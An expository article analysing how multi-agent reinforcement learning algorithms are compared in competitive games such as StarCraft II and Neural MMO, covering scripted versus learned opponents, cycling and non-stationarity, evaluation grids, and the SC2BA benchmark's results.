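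None of these battles used a scripted army, so we can't tell whether the four algorithms would have ranked differently against one. The paper also includes a cooperative task with no opponent, in which every agent picks a number from 0 to 9 and the total should come close to a target. With 500 or 1,000 agents, MF-AC learned this task well and independent Q-learning failed completely, which is the reverse of their order in battle. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, so the reversal may not be due to the lack of an opponent.

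Independent Q-learning's second place may also depend on how the contest was set up. *Decentralized Mean Field Games* (2021) repeated its experiments on the Battle game 30 times with MF-Q, MF-AC, independent Q-learning and two newer methods. In this newer set-up, where every agent had its own networks and learned only from its own experience, independent Q-learning did worse than the others.

### 210 teams on two StarCraft maps

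Leroy and colleagues ran the most informative of the early StarCraft comparisons, because they tested the same teams both against a bot and against one another. They modified SMAC so that a learned team could control either army, and used the maps 3m and 3s5z.

Their bot follows two rules. Its units walk towards the other team's starting point, stopping when they reach the far side of the map, and they shoot at the nearest enemy in range. Unlike SMAC's default enemy, the bot ignores what its targets are doing, and it was harder to beat.

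They used three value-based algorithms: QMIX, which was already established, and two extensions of it, MAVEN and QVMix. MAVEN adds a variable, chosen at the start of each episode, that shifts the whole team's behaviour so that it explores more varied strategies. QVMix adds a learned estimate of how good each situation is and uses it to train the action values.

Each algorithm trained teams in three ways.

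| Opponent in training | Teams per algorithm | Game steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| The bot | 10 | 10 million per team |
| The team itself (self-play) | 10 | 5 million per team |
| A population of five learning teams, including itself | 50, in ten populations | at least 50 million per population |

That makes 70 teams per algorithm and 210 on each map. Every team learned from 10 million samples. Self-play needed only 5 million game steps to collect them because both sides of each game supplied experience to the same team. The number of steps for a population is less clear. It would be 25 million rather than 50 million if, as the paper also states, self-play needs a fifth as many steps as a population.

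After training, the frozen teams played one another, and Leroy and colleagues used the results to calculate Elo ratings. As in chess, a higher Elo rating predicts more wins. They rated each algorithm's 70 teams separately and then all 210 together, each time with and without the bot.

On 3m, teams trained against the bot beat it most often, whichever algorithm had trained them, but they did worst against other learned teams. Self-play teams and population teams both won more than 60% of their games against the bot-trained teams on average.

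The bot always comes to attack, so a team that trains against it can learn to shoot well without learning to look for an enemy. Teams that train against other learners have to cross the map and find their opponents first. Leroy and colleagues mention this difference to explain why self-play is harder to learn, but it may also be part of the reason skills learned against the bot transferred badly.

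On 3s5z, the bot was stronger than all the learned teams, and most of them rarely beat it. QMIX and QVMix teams that had trained against it started to win some games towards the end of training, as did some of QVMix's population teams. Training against this stronger opponent was still the worst preparation for playing other learned teams.

Leroy and colleagues also note that adding the bot to the pool on 3s5z left the order of the teams unchanged. The bot could hardly have changed the order, because each team plays only 20 games against it, out of 1,400 in the pool with 70 learned teams and 4,200 in the pool with 210. Comparing win rates against the bot with win rates against learned teams is a much better test, and at least on 3m the two give opposite rankings of the training methods.

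The ranking of the algorithms changed less clearly. On the 3m map, QVMix teams from self-play and populations learned to beat the bot sooner than the corresponding QMIX teams and did better against it. But in the pool of all 210 teams, QMIX teams reached the highest ratings, while QVMix's ratings varied less. On 3s5z, QVMix teams had the highest ratings. MAVEN teams had the lowest ratings on both maps, despite MAVEN's extra exploration.

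### Were the populations really better?

Leroy and colleagues conclude that training in a population is best for facing a variety of opponents. Their ratings support this for the strongest teams, but the evidence for the average team is mixed.

On the 3m map, population teams beat self-play teams early in training. By the end, the self-play teams trained with QMIX and QVMix won more of the games between the two groups. On 3s5z, population teams won only slightly more often than self-play teams. With MAVEN, however, populations did not produce the best teams on that map, and the three training methods differed less. Leroy and colleagues repeated the MAVEN experiments but could not explain the result.

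The populations did best when only the strongest team from each was counted. Teams from the same population differed widely, so choosing the best of five helped a great deal, but the self-play runs had no such selection. A fairer comparison would also take the best of five self-play runs, which together would need 25 million game steps. The selection also used the same ratings that served as the final score, so it favoured teams that had been lucky in those games.

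The make-up of the pool may also have raised the populations' ratings. Of the 70 teams trained by each algorithm, 50 came from populations, so a population team played most of its rated games against other population teams, including four that it had trained with.

Whether training against a bot is the best way to beat it also seems to depend on the bot and the game. Li and colleagues later found that QMIX and DOP teams trained against learned opponents beat StarCraft's built-in bots more often than teams trained only against those bots.

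### Competitions with scripted and learned stages

Public competitions provide evidence from many more designers. In Neural MMO, 16 teams of eight agents gather resources and fight on a large map. Two competitions in 2022 tested entries against fixed opponents and against each other.

*The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition with three stages. Each entry first played ten games against 15 scripted teams. If it finished first in at least four, it could face 15 teams that the organisers had trained by reinforcement learning. In the last stage, the qualifying entries played each other, each in at least 1,000 matches.

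Twenty-two participants won all ten games against the scripts, but only three had a perfect score against the organisers' learned teams, so the learned opponents separated entries that the scripts could not. The top three entries from the first stage kept steady rankings throughout, and one of them, from a participant called realikun, won every stage. Most of the others moved up and down in the rankings. An entry called Vanilla did well against the scripts but poorly in both later stages.

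Some of this movement may come from the difference in scoring. Against the organisers' teams, the score was the share of games in which an entry finished first. When the entries played each other, the organisers used TrueSkill, a rating based on the whole finishing order. An entry that often came second would do badly on the first measure but well on the second.

The earlier competition had a similar result. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that some participants ranked high in the first or second stage but lost their advantage when they played other participants. The second-stage opponents were learned policies, so entrants could specialise in beating a fixed set of learned teams, just as algorithms specialise in beating SMAC's script.

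### Learned opponents and strong opponents

The organisers' learned teams in Neural MMO were also much stronger than their scripts, so strength alone could have changed the ranking. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) suggests the same. It reports perfect scores against four simple bots that rush to attack, and differences between two versions of its method appeared only against four better opponents. Three of those four are also bots and one is a neural network, so a scripted opponent can evidently reveal differences if it is strong enough.

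Learned opponents can be weaker than scripted ones if they haven't trained for long enough. Hawili and colleagues ran a 7,200-game tournament between six learned teams and three scripted ones, and every learned team finished above every script. But after 40 million steps of training, all six learned teams were still losing to the scripts, and they needed between 51 and 166 million steps to win half of those games. The eventual winner, a team trained with recurrent IPPO (a relative of MAPPO without the centralised critic), won 579 of 600 games against the same three scripts after 250 million steps.

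A training opponent's strength does not fully explain how well it prepares a team, though. On 3s5z, Leroy and colleagues' bot was stronger than every learned team, but training against it prepared teams badly for weaker learned opponents. Those opponents played differently from anything the teams had faced in training.

Beating a learned opponent also doesn't guarantee playing well against a built-in one. Hawili and colleagues cite an experiment in Google Research Football, a simulated football game, in which an agent trained against a frozen earlier agent learned to beat it but played poorly against the game's built-in bot.

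## Why does a learning opponent keep changing, and what does that do to the results?

Most of the contests so far tested frozen policies, but many of those policies had trained against opponents that were also learning. A learning opponent changes because its reward depends on winning. When one team finds a good attack, the other starts to lose, and its algorithm adjusts its policy until the attack stops working. The first team then has to adjust as well. This makes training harder, and it makes win rates recorded during training hard to interpret because each is measured against a different version of the opponent.

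### Experience that goes out of date

A team can treat an opponent whose policy is fixed as part of the environment, because averaging over the opponent's actions gives fixed probabilities of moving from one state to the next. When the opponent is learning, each update to its policy changes those probabilities, even though the rules of the game stay the same. Researchers call such a learning problem non-stationary.

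Suppose a marine in 3m has 6 hit points left, so one more hit will kill it, and a healthy teammate steps in front of it. The one remaining enemy shoots at the nearest marine 90% of the time and at the weakest marine otherwise, so the hurt marine has a 90% chance of surviving the next shot. If the enemy then learns to shoot at the weakest marine 80% of the time, the same move in the same situation gives the hurt marine a 20% chance of surviving.

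Value-based methods such as QMIX learn from a store of past games. If the store holds 1,000 examples of this move from before the change and 200 from after it, the average survival rate in the data is about 78%, although the true rate is now 20%. Policy-based methods such as MAPPO learn mostly from fresh games, but their critics also need time to correct old estimates.

Some algorithms avoid part of the problem. MADDPG's critics receive the opponents' actions during training, and the immediate effect of a given combination of actions doesn't depend on the policies that chose them. The long-term value of those actions still depends on the opponents' later behavior, which keeps changing. Littman's minimax-Q goes further by always assuming the most damaging reply, so the values it tries to learn stay the same whatever the opponent does. Few of the algorithms in the StarCraft contests have any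 comparable protection, because their designers had cooperative problems in mind.

### Two learners at matching pennies

The effect on win rates is easiest to see in matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Let p and q be their probabilities of choosing heads, and write x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1. A value of 0 then means a fair coin, 1 means always heads and −1 means always tails. Player 1 wins with probability

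(1 + xy) / 2

Both players learn by following the gradient, which means that they shift their probabilities a little in the direction that would win more often against the other's current policy. If player 2 favours heads, player 1 should choose heads more often, and if player 1 favours heads, player 2 should choose tails more often:

new x = x + cy

new y = y − cx

The table uses a step size c of 0.1. Player 1 starts by choosing heads 80% of the time, and player 2 starts with a fair coin. In the last column, player 1's current policy plays a stored copy of player 2's policy from update 16.

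| Updates | Player 1 chooses heads | Player 2 chooses heads | Player 1 wins | Player 1 wins against the stored copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% | 50.0% | 30.5% |
| 8 | 72% | 28% | 40.3% | 35.8% |
| 16 | 49% | 18% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| 24 | 25% | 27% | 61.4% | 66.1% |
| 32 | 15% | 52% | 48.8% | 72.8% |
| 40 | 26% | 77% | 36.7% | 65.8% |
| 48 | 53% | 88% | 52.1% | 48.2% |
| 56 | 80% | 76% | 65.5% | 30.3% |
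| 64 | 91% | 46% | 46.8% | 23.3% |

Player 1's win rate rises from 40% to 61% between updates 8 and 24, then falls to 37% by update 40. Neither player gets better at the game, even though each responds correctly to the other at every step, so the rise only looks like rapid learning. The best policy is to choose heads or tails with equal probability, and player 1 ends up further from it than it started. An opponent who knew player 1's policy could always choose tails and win 80% of games at the start and 91% after 64 updates.

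The swings grow because both players update at the same time. Squaring and adding the two update rules shows that x² + y², the squared distance from the pair of fair coins, is multiplied by 1 + c² with every update, a 1% increase here. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, show that the distance stays bounded if the players take turns updating, although their strategies still cycle.

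Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, studied learning with infinitely small gradient steps. They proved that in all games with two players and two actions each, the average payoffs approach those of a Nash equilibrium, even if the policies never settle. In matching pennies, the equilibrium payoff corresponds to winning half the games, so we can't tell from a long-run win rate of 50% whether two learners have settled on the equilibrium or are still changing their policies in response to each other.

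Real policies are neural networks, whose weights affect the action probabilities only indirectly. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends the result on cycles to players who adjust the parameters of a function that produces those probabilities, but only for certain starting points.

### Why teams make it worse

Bailey and colleagues list several remedies for games between two individual players. These modified gradient methods provably reach the equilibrium when the game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, but the guarantees don't carry over to teams.

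*Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2021) introduces a version of matching pennies for two teams of two. Each player independently chooses heads or tails. If teammates make the same choice on both teams, the teams play ordinary matching pennies for one point. If they do so on only one team, the other team loses ω points to it, where ω is between 0 and 1. If they do so on neither team, no points are exchanged.

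The only Nash equilibrium, in which all four players toss fair coins, is unstable. If the penalty is 0.5 and the opponents toss fair coins, two teammates who also toss fair coins earn nothing on average, while two who always choose heads earn 0.25 points per game. So once one player drifts towards heads, the teammate gains by following, and the other team can then exploit them by choosing tails. Kalogiannis and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient learning and three standard variants fail to converge from almost every starting point. Two of these variants, the extragradient and optimistic methods, are remedies that work for two players. In a modified version of the game, even the time-averaged policies settled at points that were not equilibria. A new method with a stabilising feedback term did converge, but the proof requires the players to start close to the equilibrium.

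A more recent result suggests that no simple fix will work for every team game. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, proved that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete when two players face two others. The problem is therefore as hard as finding an equilibrium in games where the players' interests need not be opposed, for which no efficient algorithm is known. With one player on each side, linear programming finds an equilibrium efficiently. Anagnostides and colleagues see the hardness of the team problem as an explanation for the failures that Kalogiannis and colleagues found.

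Given these two results, researchers cannot assume that two learning teams will settle down if they train long enough. But neither result shows that QMIX or MAPPO teams have to cycle on a StarCraft map, because the hardness proof concerns the worst case, and Kalogiannis and colleagues chose a game in which every equilibrium requires randomising.

### Improvement, cycling and forgetting

When a team's win rate rises during training, the team may have improved, so that it beats opponents it used to lose to and still beats the ones it could already beat. It may instead be cycling, as in matching pennies, where each gain against the current opponent comes with a loss against an earlier one.

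Forgetting is a related problem. If the enemy stops using a certain attack, the team gets no more practice against it, and later updates to the network can erase the defence. Cycling involves forgetting, but a team can also forget without cycling if the enemy never returns to the old attack. The win rate then doesn't reflect the missing defence until the team meets a different opponent.

Both problems are common in practice. Much of the evidence comes from co-evolution, in which two populations of policies, such as predators and prey, evolve against each other through variation and selection. Reviewing this work, Simione and Nolfi (2019) report that populations most often cycled, repeatedly abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies.

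*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common training scheme in which each side freezes its policy in turn while the other adapts. It notes that policies trained this way specialise in beating one opponent and forget how to beat its past versions. *AgilePE* (2026), which is about drones that chase each other, adds that one side can collapse altogether.

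Li and colleagues attribute the fluctuating win rates in their paired StarCraft contests to each algorithm adjusting to the other. That is plausible, but such adjustment could equally mean that both algorithms are improving or that they are cycling through the same strategies.

### The Red Queen problem

A flat curve is just as hard to interpret. If predators and prey get faster at the same rate, the predators catch as many prey as before, even though both have improved. In 1995, Cliff and Miller named this problem in co-evolution after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists had already used the same image for species that keep adapting but remain just as likely to die out.

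Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, conclude that graphs of performance against current opponents are "effectively meaningless" as a measure of progress. An observer can't use them to tell whether a population is improving, cycling or drifting at random. This judgment is a little too harsh for a contest between two algorithms, because the graph still shows which side is ahead at each moment.

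A win rate that stays near 0% or 100% is ambiguous too. One side may have become so strong that the other loses whatever it does. Small improvements by the losing side then don't change the results, so it has nothing to learn from and may stop improving. Cartlidge and Bullock call this disengagement.

When one team overtakes the other during training, it may have improved faster, or the other team may have got worse at beating it. Playing the final version of each team against early versions of the other would help to separate these explanations. Leroy and colleagues saved each team's network every 200,000 timesteps, so researchers with those files could run this test without further training.

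### Playing against the past

Cliff and Miller's method stores the best individual from each generation on both sides. After the run, each stored individual plays the other side's best individuals from its own generation and all earlier ones, and the results fill a grid. If a population has made steady progress, its members beat older opponents by larger margins. If it has cycled regularly, wins and losses form diagonal bands in the grid.

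Storing a single old opponent isn't enough to measure progress. In the matching pennies table, player 1's results against the copy from update 16 improve steadily until update 32, so anyone who stopped there would report progress. The decline appears only with more training or against copies from other updates.

Cartlidge and Bullock tested the full grid on rock, paper, scissors by evolving two populations of 20 players against each other for 256 generations. The populations went through a full cycle about every 40 generations, and the grid showed the expected bands, although they became clear only after image processing. They also found 22 grids in other papers, none of which had regular bands. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress and ten showed an irregular patchwork. Such a patchwork can come from irregular cycles or from random drift, and researchers have to look at what the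 policies do to tell which, because the grid alone is not enough.

In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) used a similar grid for a simulated one-on-one badminton game. Ding saved a policy every 200,000 steps up to six million and played the saved policies against all 30 versions, for 200 rallies per pairing. Patches in the grid suggested that some policies did badly against particular styles, including older ones, and that the results may be intransitive. With 200 rallies, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points, so a group of neighbouring cells is much better evidence of a weakness than one surprising cell.

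Another limitation of the grid is that all its opponents come from the same run. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) distinguishes progress against current opponents, past opponents and all possible opponents. Nobody can measure the last directly, but testing against opponents from later in the run or from independent runs gives an indication. The paper compares four ways of evolving predator and prey robots, with ten runs of each. All four led to progress overall, but with three of them the robots sometimes got worse from one phase to the next.

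Many researchers also keep a hall of fame, a collection of the strongest policies from earlier in training. Testing against it takes less computation than testing against a complete history, and shows whether a team can still beat strong old opponents. But it can miss a weakness against an unusual style that was too mediocre to be included. If the team also trains against the hall of fame, a good score may only mean that it has learned to beat those particular policies.

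Testing against a fixed opponent, usually a script, makes results comparable throughout training and across separate runs. In *Territory Paint Wars*, such a test revealed a collapse while the self-play win rate stayed near 50%. *PillagerBench* (2025) tested teams of language-model agents, which do not learn by reinforcement learning, in two Minecraft games. The agents played against copies of themselves for 20 episodes, with regular tests against built-in opponents. In one game their average points difference improved from −8 to −1.8 after 15 episodes, and in the other it fell from 3 to −5.2 after 20. According to the paper, the opponent's strategy matters much more in the second game, where the agents had adapted too closely to their own.

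Testing a team against a reference opponent exposes only the weaknesses that opponent can exploit. Once the team wins nearly every time, further improvement no longer shows in the score, and a falling score may mean only that the team has stopped specialising against that opponent.

### Training against frozen opponents

Stored policies are also useful as training opponents. A team that keeps meeting old attacks has a reason to keep its defences against them. In fictitious self-play, the learner trains against a uniform mixture of all earlier policies. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that this wastes many games on weak opponents and describes a prioritised version, which chooses opponents according to x, the learner's win rate against each one. Suppose the learner beats three stored opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. If opponents are weighted by (1 − x)², the learner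 plays the hardest one in 76% of games. If they are weighted by x(1 − x), it plays the evenly matched one in 58%. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar used prioritised matchmaking within a larger league of opponents.

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* suggests that stored opponents help but don't solve the problem. Its simplest method draws opponents at random from an archive of past champions. The most successful method, called Generalist, uses no archive. It lets robots adapt to some of the current opponents, then tests the changes against the rest to filter out those that work only against a few. On a scale from 0 to 1, Generalist predators averaged 0.57 against the prey champions from all four methods, compared with 0.28 for predators from the simple archive. One of the best Generalist predators still had a weakness and started spinning on the spot when a particular prey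 moved back and forth in front of it.

Ding's badminton policies trained mostly against recent versions of themselves for the first three million steps, and their progress tended to level off towards the end. Ding then drew 70% of opponents from a wider range of past policies and raised the share of scripted opponents from 5% to 10%.

Training against more varied opponents doesn't always help when training is short. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports that, in this card game, PPO did slightly better after training against its current policy than after training against stored ones. The win rates were 43.5% and 40.6% against the strongest of three fixed opponents, and the gaps against the other two were also small. The paper suggests that stored opponents could still help in longer training. None of the three test opponents was an earlier version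 of the policy, so the tests couldn't show whether it had forgotten how to beat those versions.

Even if an opponent learns during training, researchers can freeze both policies for a set of test games and measure the win rate between them. When they repeat the test later in training, they are measuring a different pair of policies, which makes the curve of win rates over training hard to interpret.

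Freezing the opponents during training as well, as in the mixed mode of the StarCraft II Battle Arena, removes the non-stationarity. A lasting rise in the win rate then shows that the learner has improved against the pool, though it may be specialising in those opponents. In fictitious self-play the opponents still change, because the pool keeps growing, but each change is smaller than in paired mode. Adding one policy to a pool of 50 sampled uniformly changes the opponent in only about 2% of games, whereas every update in paired mode changes the opponent in all of them.

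## How does the StarCraft II Battle Arena run its contests, and what did they find?

The StarCraft II Battle Arena (SC2BA) tests algorithms both against an opponent that keeps learning and against a frozen pool of opponents. Li and colleagues at Nanjing University of Science and Technology released it in December 2025 and used it to compare five value-based algorithms (QMIX, VDN, QPLEX, QTRAN and IQL) and three policy-based ones (DOP, FOP and COMA). DOP did best when both sides were learning and had equal armies, but one extra marine affected the outcome more than the choice of algorithm did.

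### Two learned teams on one map

SC2BA is a modified version of SMAC in which a second learned team, called blue, replaces the scripted enemy of the red team. A battle runs as follows:

1. The researcher chooses the units, the starting positions and the algorithm for each side. Every battle uses the same map file, whereas SMAC needs a separate file for each scenario.
2. Each unit observes what lies within its sight range, and the units of both teams choose their actions.
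3. The platform translates these choices into StarCraft II commands, and the game carries them out.
4. Each team receives its own reward.
5. The battle ends when one team is dead or time runs out.

Training runs in a companion library called APyMARL (Adversarial PyMARL). The original PyMARL can train only one team, because the game controls the enemy. APyMARL handles two teams, each with its own algorithm, observations and rewards. It can also load two trained teams, so researchers could use it to play frozen policies against each other.

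SC2BA places the two armies symmetrically around the centre of the map so that neither algorithm gains from its side. After watching many replays, Li and colleagues found that formation matters even in small battles. Three marines in a vertical line, all facing the enemy, win more often than three in a horizontal line, presumably because all three can start shooting at once. The platform also mirrors what the teams observe, so both see the battle as if from the same side.

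As in SMAC, a team earns rewards for damage and kills. It loses points for its own injuries and deaths and for losing the battle, and both teams lose points if time runs out with survivors on each side. Without a penalty for draws, a team that expects to lose could do better by staying out of range. Hawili and colleagues found similar behavior in their own game, where teams learned to hide at home until the reward discouraged it. The draw penalty also means the game is no longer strictly zero-sum, because both teams lose points in a draw.

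| Scenario | Red team | Blue team | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m, 8m, 25m | 3, 8 or 25 marines | the same | both modes |
| 2s3z | 2 stalkers, 3 zealots | the same | both modes |
| 3s5z | 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | the same | both modes |
| 1c3s5z | 1 colossus, 3 stalkers, 5 zealots | the same | both modes |
| MMM | 1 medivac, 2 marauders, 7 marines | the same | both modes |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 marines | 6 marines | mixed mode, one paired test |
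| 10m_vs_11m | 10 marines | 11 marines | mixed mode |
| MMM2 | 1 medivac, 2 marauders, 7 marines | 1 medivac, 3 marauders, 8 marines | mixed mode |

The units keep their strengths and weaknesses from the game. A colossus, for example, does 30 points of damage to a lightly armoured zealot but only 20 to a stalker. So in the scenarios with several types of unit, a good team has to decide which units should attack which enemies, as well as concentrate its fire.

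### From battles to scores

In paired mode, each of the eight algorithms trains against all eight, including itself, in the seven scenarios with equal armies. Training lasts ten million steps, five times as long as in SMAC, because Li and colleagues expected it to take longer to tell which of two evenly matched algorithms is better.

The scoring follows SMAC's protocol. At regular intervals, the teams play 32 test battles without random exploratory moves, and the result is the median win rate across five training runs. Suppose QMIX wins 12, 14, 16, 17 and 26 of its 32 games against VDN in the five runs. Its result is 16 out of 32, or 50%, and would be the same if QMIX had won 18 games in its best run instead of 26. An algorithm's score in a scenario is the average of its eight medians, and its overall score is the average over the seven scenarios.

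In paired mode, unlike in games against a script, every win for one algorithm is a loss for another, so the average score over all eight is 50% if there are no draws and lower if there are. Games against itself also pull each algorithm's score towards the middle. An algorithm that won every game against the other seven and half its games against itself would score (7 × 100 + 50) / 8, or about 94%.

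### DOP in front, with QMIX close behind

Win rates in paired mode fluctuated throughout because each team kept adapting to the other. DOP took an early lead. QMIX, VDN and QPLEX improved quickly and ended close to DOP, while the policy-based methods tended to decline as training went on. Li and colleagues interpret the value-based methods' rising win rates as a sign that these methods gradually get better at adapting to a changing opponent. But the methods play each other, so the rise of one group partly accounts for the decline of the other. If the five value-based methods each gain six points and draws stay equally common, the three policy-based methods must lose ten points each on average, even if every team is improving.

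Li and colleagues also conclude from the fluctuations that no fixed strategy guarantees victory in paired mode. For equal armies in mirrored positions, this is true whether or not the curves fluctuate, because no strategy can always beat a copy of itself.

DOP led for most of the training in four of the seven scenarios, and QMIX did in two. The other algorithms only occasionally led in any scenario. An algorithm counts as the leader if its win rate is the highest by at least 1/32, which is one extra win in a set of 32 test games. A lead that small could easily occur by chance in a single set.

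| Scenarios | Li and colleagues' class | Result in paired mode |
|---|---|---|
| 3m | easy | Most algorithms finish within a narrow range |
| 8m, 2s3z | easy | DOP and QMIX are almost level at the end |
| 3s5z, 1c3s5z | hard | DOP and FOP both do well |
| MMM | hard | DOP has a large lead |
| 25m | hard | DOP has a large lead and FOP struggles |

The classes depend on the number and variety of units. Samvelyan and colleagues had instead classed SMAC's scenarios by results, and counted 3s5z as easy because QMIX won 97% of its games there. In paired mode with the same armies, the algorithms fell into a successful group and an unsuccessful one. An advantage of the design is that a better algorithm can still beat QMIX more often on maps where win rates against the script are almost 100%.

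The larger gaps in the hard scenarios may not reflect larger differences in skill. Every kill reduces the enemy's fire, so a small advantage early in a battle tends to grow. Good and bad moves also average out more with 25 marines on each side than with three. A team only slightly better at choosing targets might therefore win most of its games in 25m but just over half in 3m.

Li and colleagues say that policy-based methods are more effective in the hard scenarios, but the evidence for the family as a whole is weak. COMA was the weakest of the eight algorithms, FOP did well only in some scenarios, and DOP borrows value decomposition from value-based methods. The finding is mainly about DOP. Li and colleagues attribute DOP's success to the way it combines stored experience with fresh games, but they did not report testing it without this feature, so the explanation remains a guess.

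They also describe all the value-based methods except QTRAN as performing at about the same level. If that includes IQL, whose agents ignore each other's learning, the result differs sharply from SMAC. There, Samvelyan and colleagues measured win rates against the script on 3s5z of 10% for IQL, 84% for VDN and 97% for QMIX.

### Nine frozen opponents

In mixed mode, the opponent in each battle is picked at random from a frozen pool of nine, made up of one pre-trained team from each of the eight algorithms and the built-in bot. Training lasts two million steps, as in SMAC, because Li and colleagues wanted to reward algorithms that learn from few games. They used all ten scenarios, and the algorithm under test controls the smaller army when the sides are unequal.

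The curves rose more steadily than in paired mode. DOP kept improving and reached an average win rate of about 80%. QTRAN started below FOP but overtook it, and all the value-based methods finished ahead of FOP and COMA. IQL and COMA did badly in the larger battles and stayed below 40% in scenarios such as MMM and 25m.

Li and colleagues attribute the smoother curves to the fixed opponents. That is probably the main reason, but the two sets of curves also differ in length and cover different scenarios. Their levels can't be compared either, because in mixed mode the frozen teams' losses don't lower any algorithm's score, so all eight algorithms can have high scores at once. DOP's 80% therefore does not show that a varied pool is easier to beat than an opponent that is learning.

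Teams with similar averages over the nine opponents can also have very different results against individual opponents. A team that wins four games in five against each opponent scores 80%, while a team that always beats seven and always loses to the other two scores 78%. In a set of 32 test battles, each opponent appears only three or four times on average, so a single test would hardly be enough to distinguish these teams. Results against the built-in bot alone contribute up to 11 percentage points to the average.

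An algorithm's score also depends on which opponents are in the pool. Comparing a new algorithm with DOP's 80% requires the same nine opponents, including the same saved networks for the eight learned ones. Training QMIX again with a different seed would produce a different opponent under the same name.

Li and colleagues also played teams from both modes against bot-trained teams and the bot itself, to see whether their skills carry over to other opponents.

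### Five marines against six

The most surprising result comes from 5m_vs_6m, where Li and colleagues trained every algorithm with five marines against six controlled by COMA, the weakest algorithm in the equal battles. All of them, including DOP, lost almost every game. No algorithm's return rose above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only QMIX occasionally made slight progress towards the end.

Li and colleagues see this as a weakness of the algorithms, which they call extremely sensitive to even slight changes in the armies. They suggest that new methods or different rewards might overcome it. But elsewhere in the paper, they argue that fair contests need equal armies because nine marines cannot beat ten. If that is right, no algorithm should be able to beat six marines with five, at least when the six fight competently.

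A simple model supports this. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester described battles in which everyone can shoot at anyone. Let A and B be the numbers of soldiers alive on the two sides, and let α and β be the rates at which one soldier on each side kills enemies. Then

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

Multiplying the first equation by αA and the second by βB gives the same right-hand side, −αβAB. It follows that

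αA² − βB²

stays constant during the battle. Because the numbers are squared, an extra soldier is worth more than an extra share of skill. With equally good soldiers, six against five leaves the square root of 36 − 25, or about 3.3 survivors. To fight to a draw, each of the five would have to be (6/5)² = 1.44 times as effective as each of the six.

*Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft* (Stanescu, Barriga and Buro, 2015) compared such equations with simulated battles from the original StarCraft. Across many types of unit, an exponent of about 1.56 predicted the outcomes better than an exponent of 2. At 1.56, about 2.5 of the six marines survive, and the five would have to be 33% more effective to draw. The model leaves out terrain, range and movement, which a clever team could exploit.

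The numbers for StarCraft II marines give much the same result. Each marine dies after eight hits. Suppose all the marines are in range, both teams fire at the same time, and neither wastes a shot.

| Volleys fired | Alive in the team of five | Alive in the team of six |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 | 3 |

The larger team wins with half its marines alive, although both teams played equally well. But if the six spread their shots evenly while the five concentrate theirs, the five win after ten volleys and lose only one marine. COMA's team therefore had to learn something, but concentrating fire is a basic skill, and the team had ten million steps to practise it.

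SMAC's results show that skill can make up for the missing marine against a scripted enemy. Samvelyan and colleagues' hand-written rule, which makes all five marines attack the nearest enemy until it dies, won no games on this map. QMIX and VDN won 70%, so their learned tactics were better than plain concentrated fire. COMA, also controlling the five marines, won 1%. In SC2BA's mixed mode, where a frozen team or the bot controlled the six marines, the best algorithms still won at most half their games.

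These tests differ because fixed opponents keep their weaknesses. A team of five can look for a mistake that the six make every time and exploit it for the rest of training. When the six are also learning, they can correct the mistake, and even a poor algorithm may become good enough for the extra marine to decide the battle. If this is right, the test against COMA mainly measures the effect of the layout, so it is poor evidence of a flaw in the eight algorithms, because a perfect algorithm might also have lost.

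Li and colleagues report only the version in which COMA has the larger army. Swapping the armies would show how much the algorithms contribute to the result. If DOP's six units beat COMA's five as completely as COMA's six beat DOP's five, the map determines the win rate, though the number of survivors could still show which algorithm fights better.

The other unequal scenarios mostly fit the model. By the square law, each of ten marines needs to be only 21% more effective to draw against eleven, and in mixed mode the algorithms did better on 10m_vs_11m than on 5m_vs_6m. MMM2 is a partial exception, because DOP and VDN did better there than on 5m_vs_6m even though the enemy also has 20% more units. Li and colleagues suggest that a larger and more varied army offers more tactics, which is plausible, since Lanchester's equations in their simple form treat all soldiers as identical.

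### Was the contest fair to the algorithms?

Li and colleagues mirror the teams' positions and views to make the battles fair. Their data could show whether this worked, because red and blue should win equally often over many runs when QMIX plays QMIX. Hawili and colleagues instead play every game in their tournament twice with the same random seed, swapping the teams' ends for the second game, which cancels out any advantage the designers overlooked.

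Treating the algorithms fairly is harder. All of them trained for the same number of steps, but the amount of training per step differs widely. In the SMAC experiments, QMIX and the other value-based methods updated their networks after every battle, using 32 stored battles each time. COMA updated its policy once after every eight battles and then discarded them. Over 800 battles, QMIX would make 800 updates from 25,600 replayed battles, while COMA would make 100 policy updates from 800 battles. If APyMARL kept these settings, which it inherited from PyMARL, an equal number of steps favours algorithms that reuse their experience. Equal steps may still be the right comparison when games take a lot of computation to run, as in StarCraft II, but a limit on computing time would make more sense when they take little.

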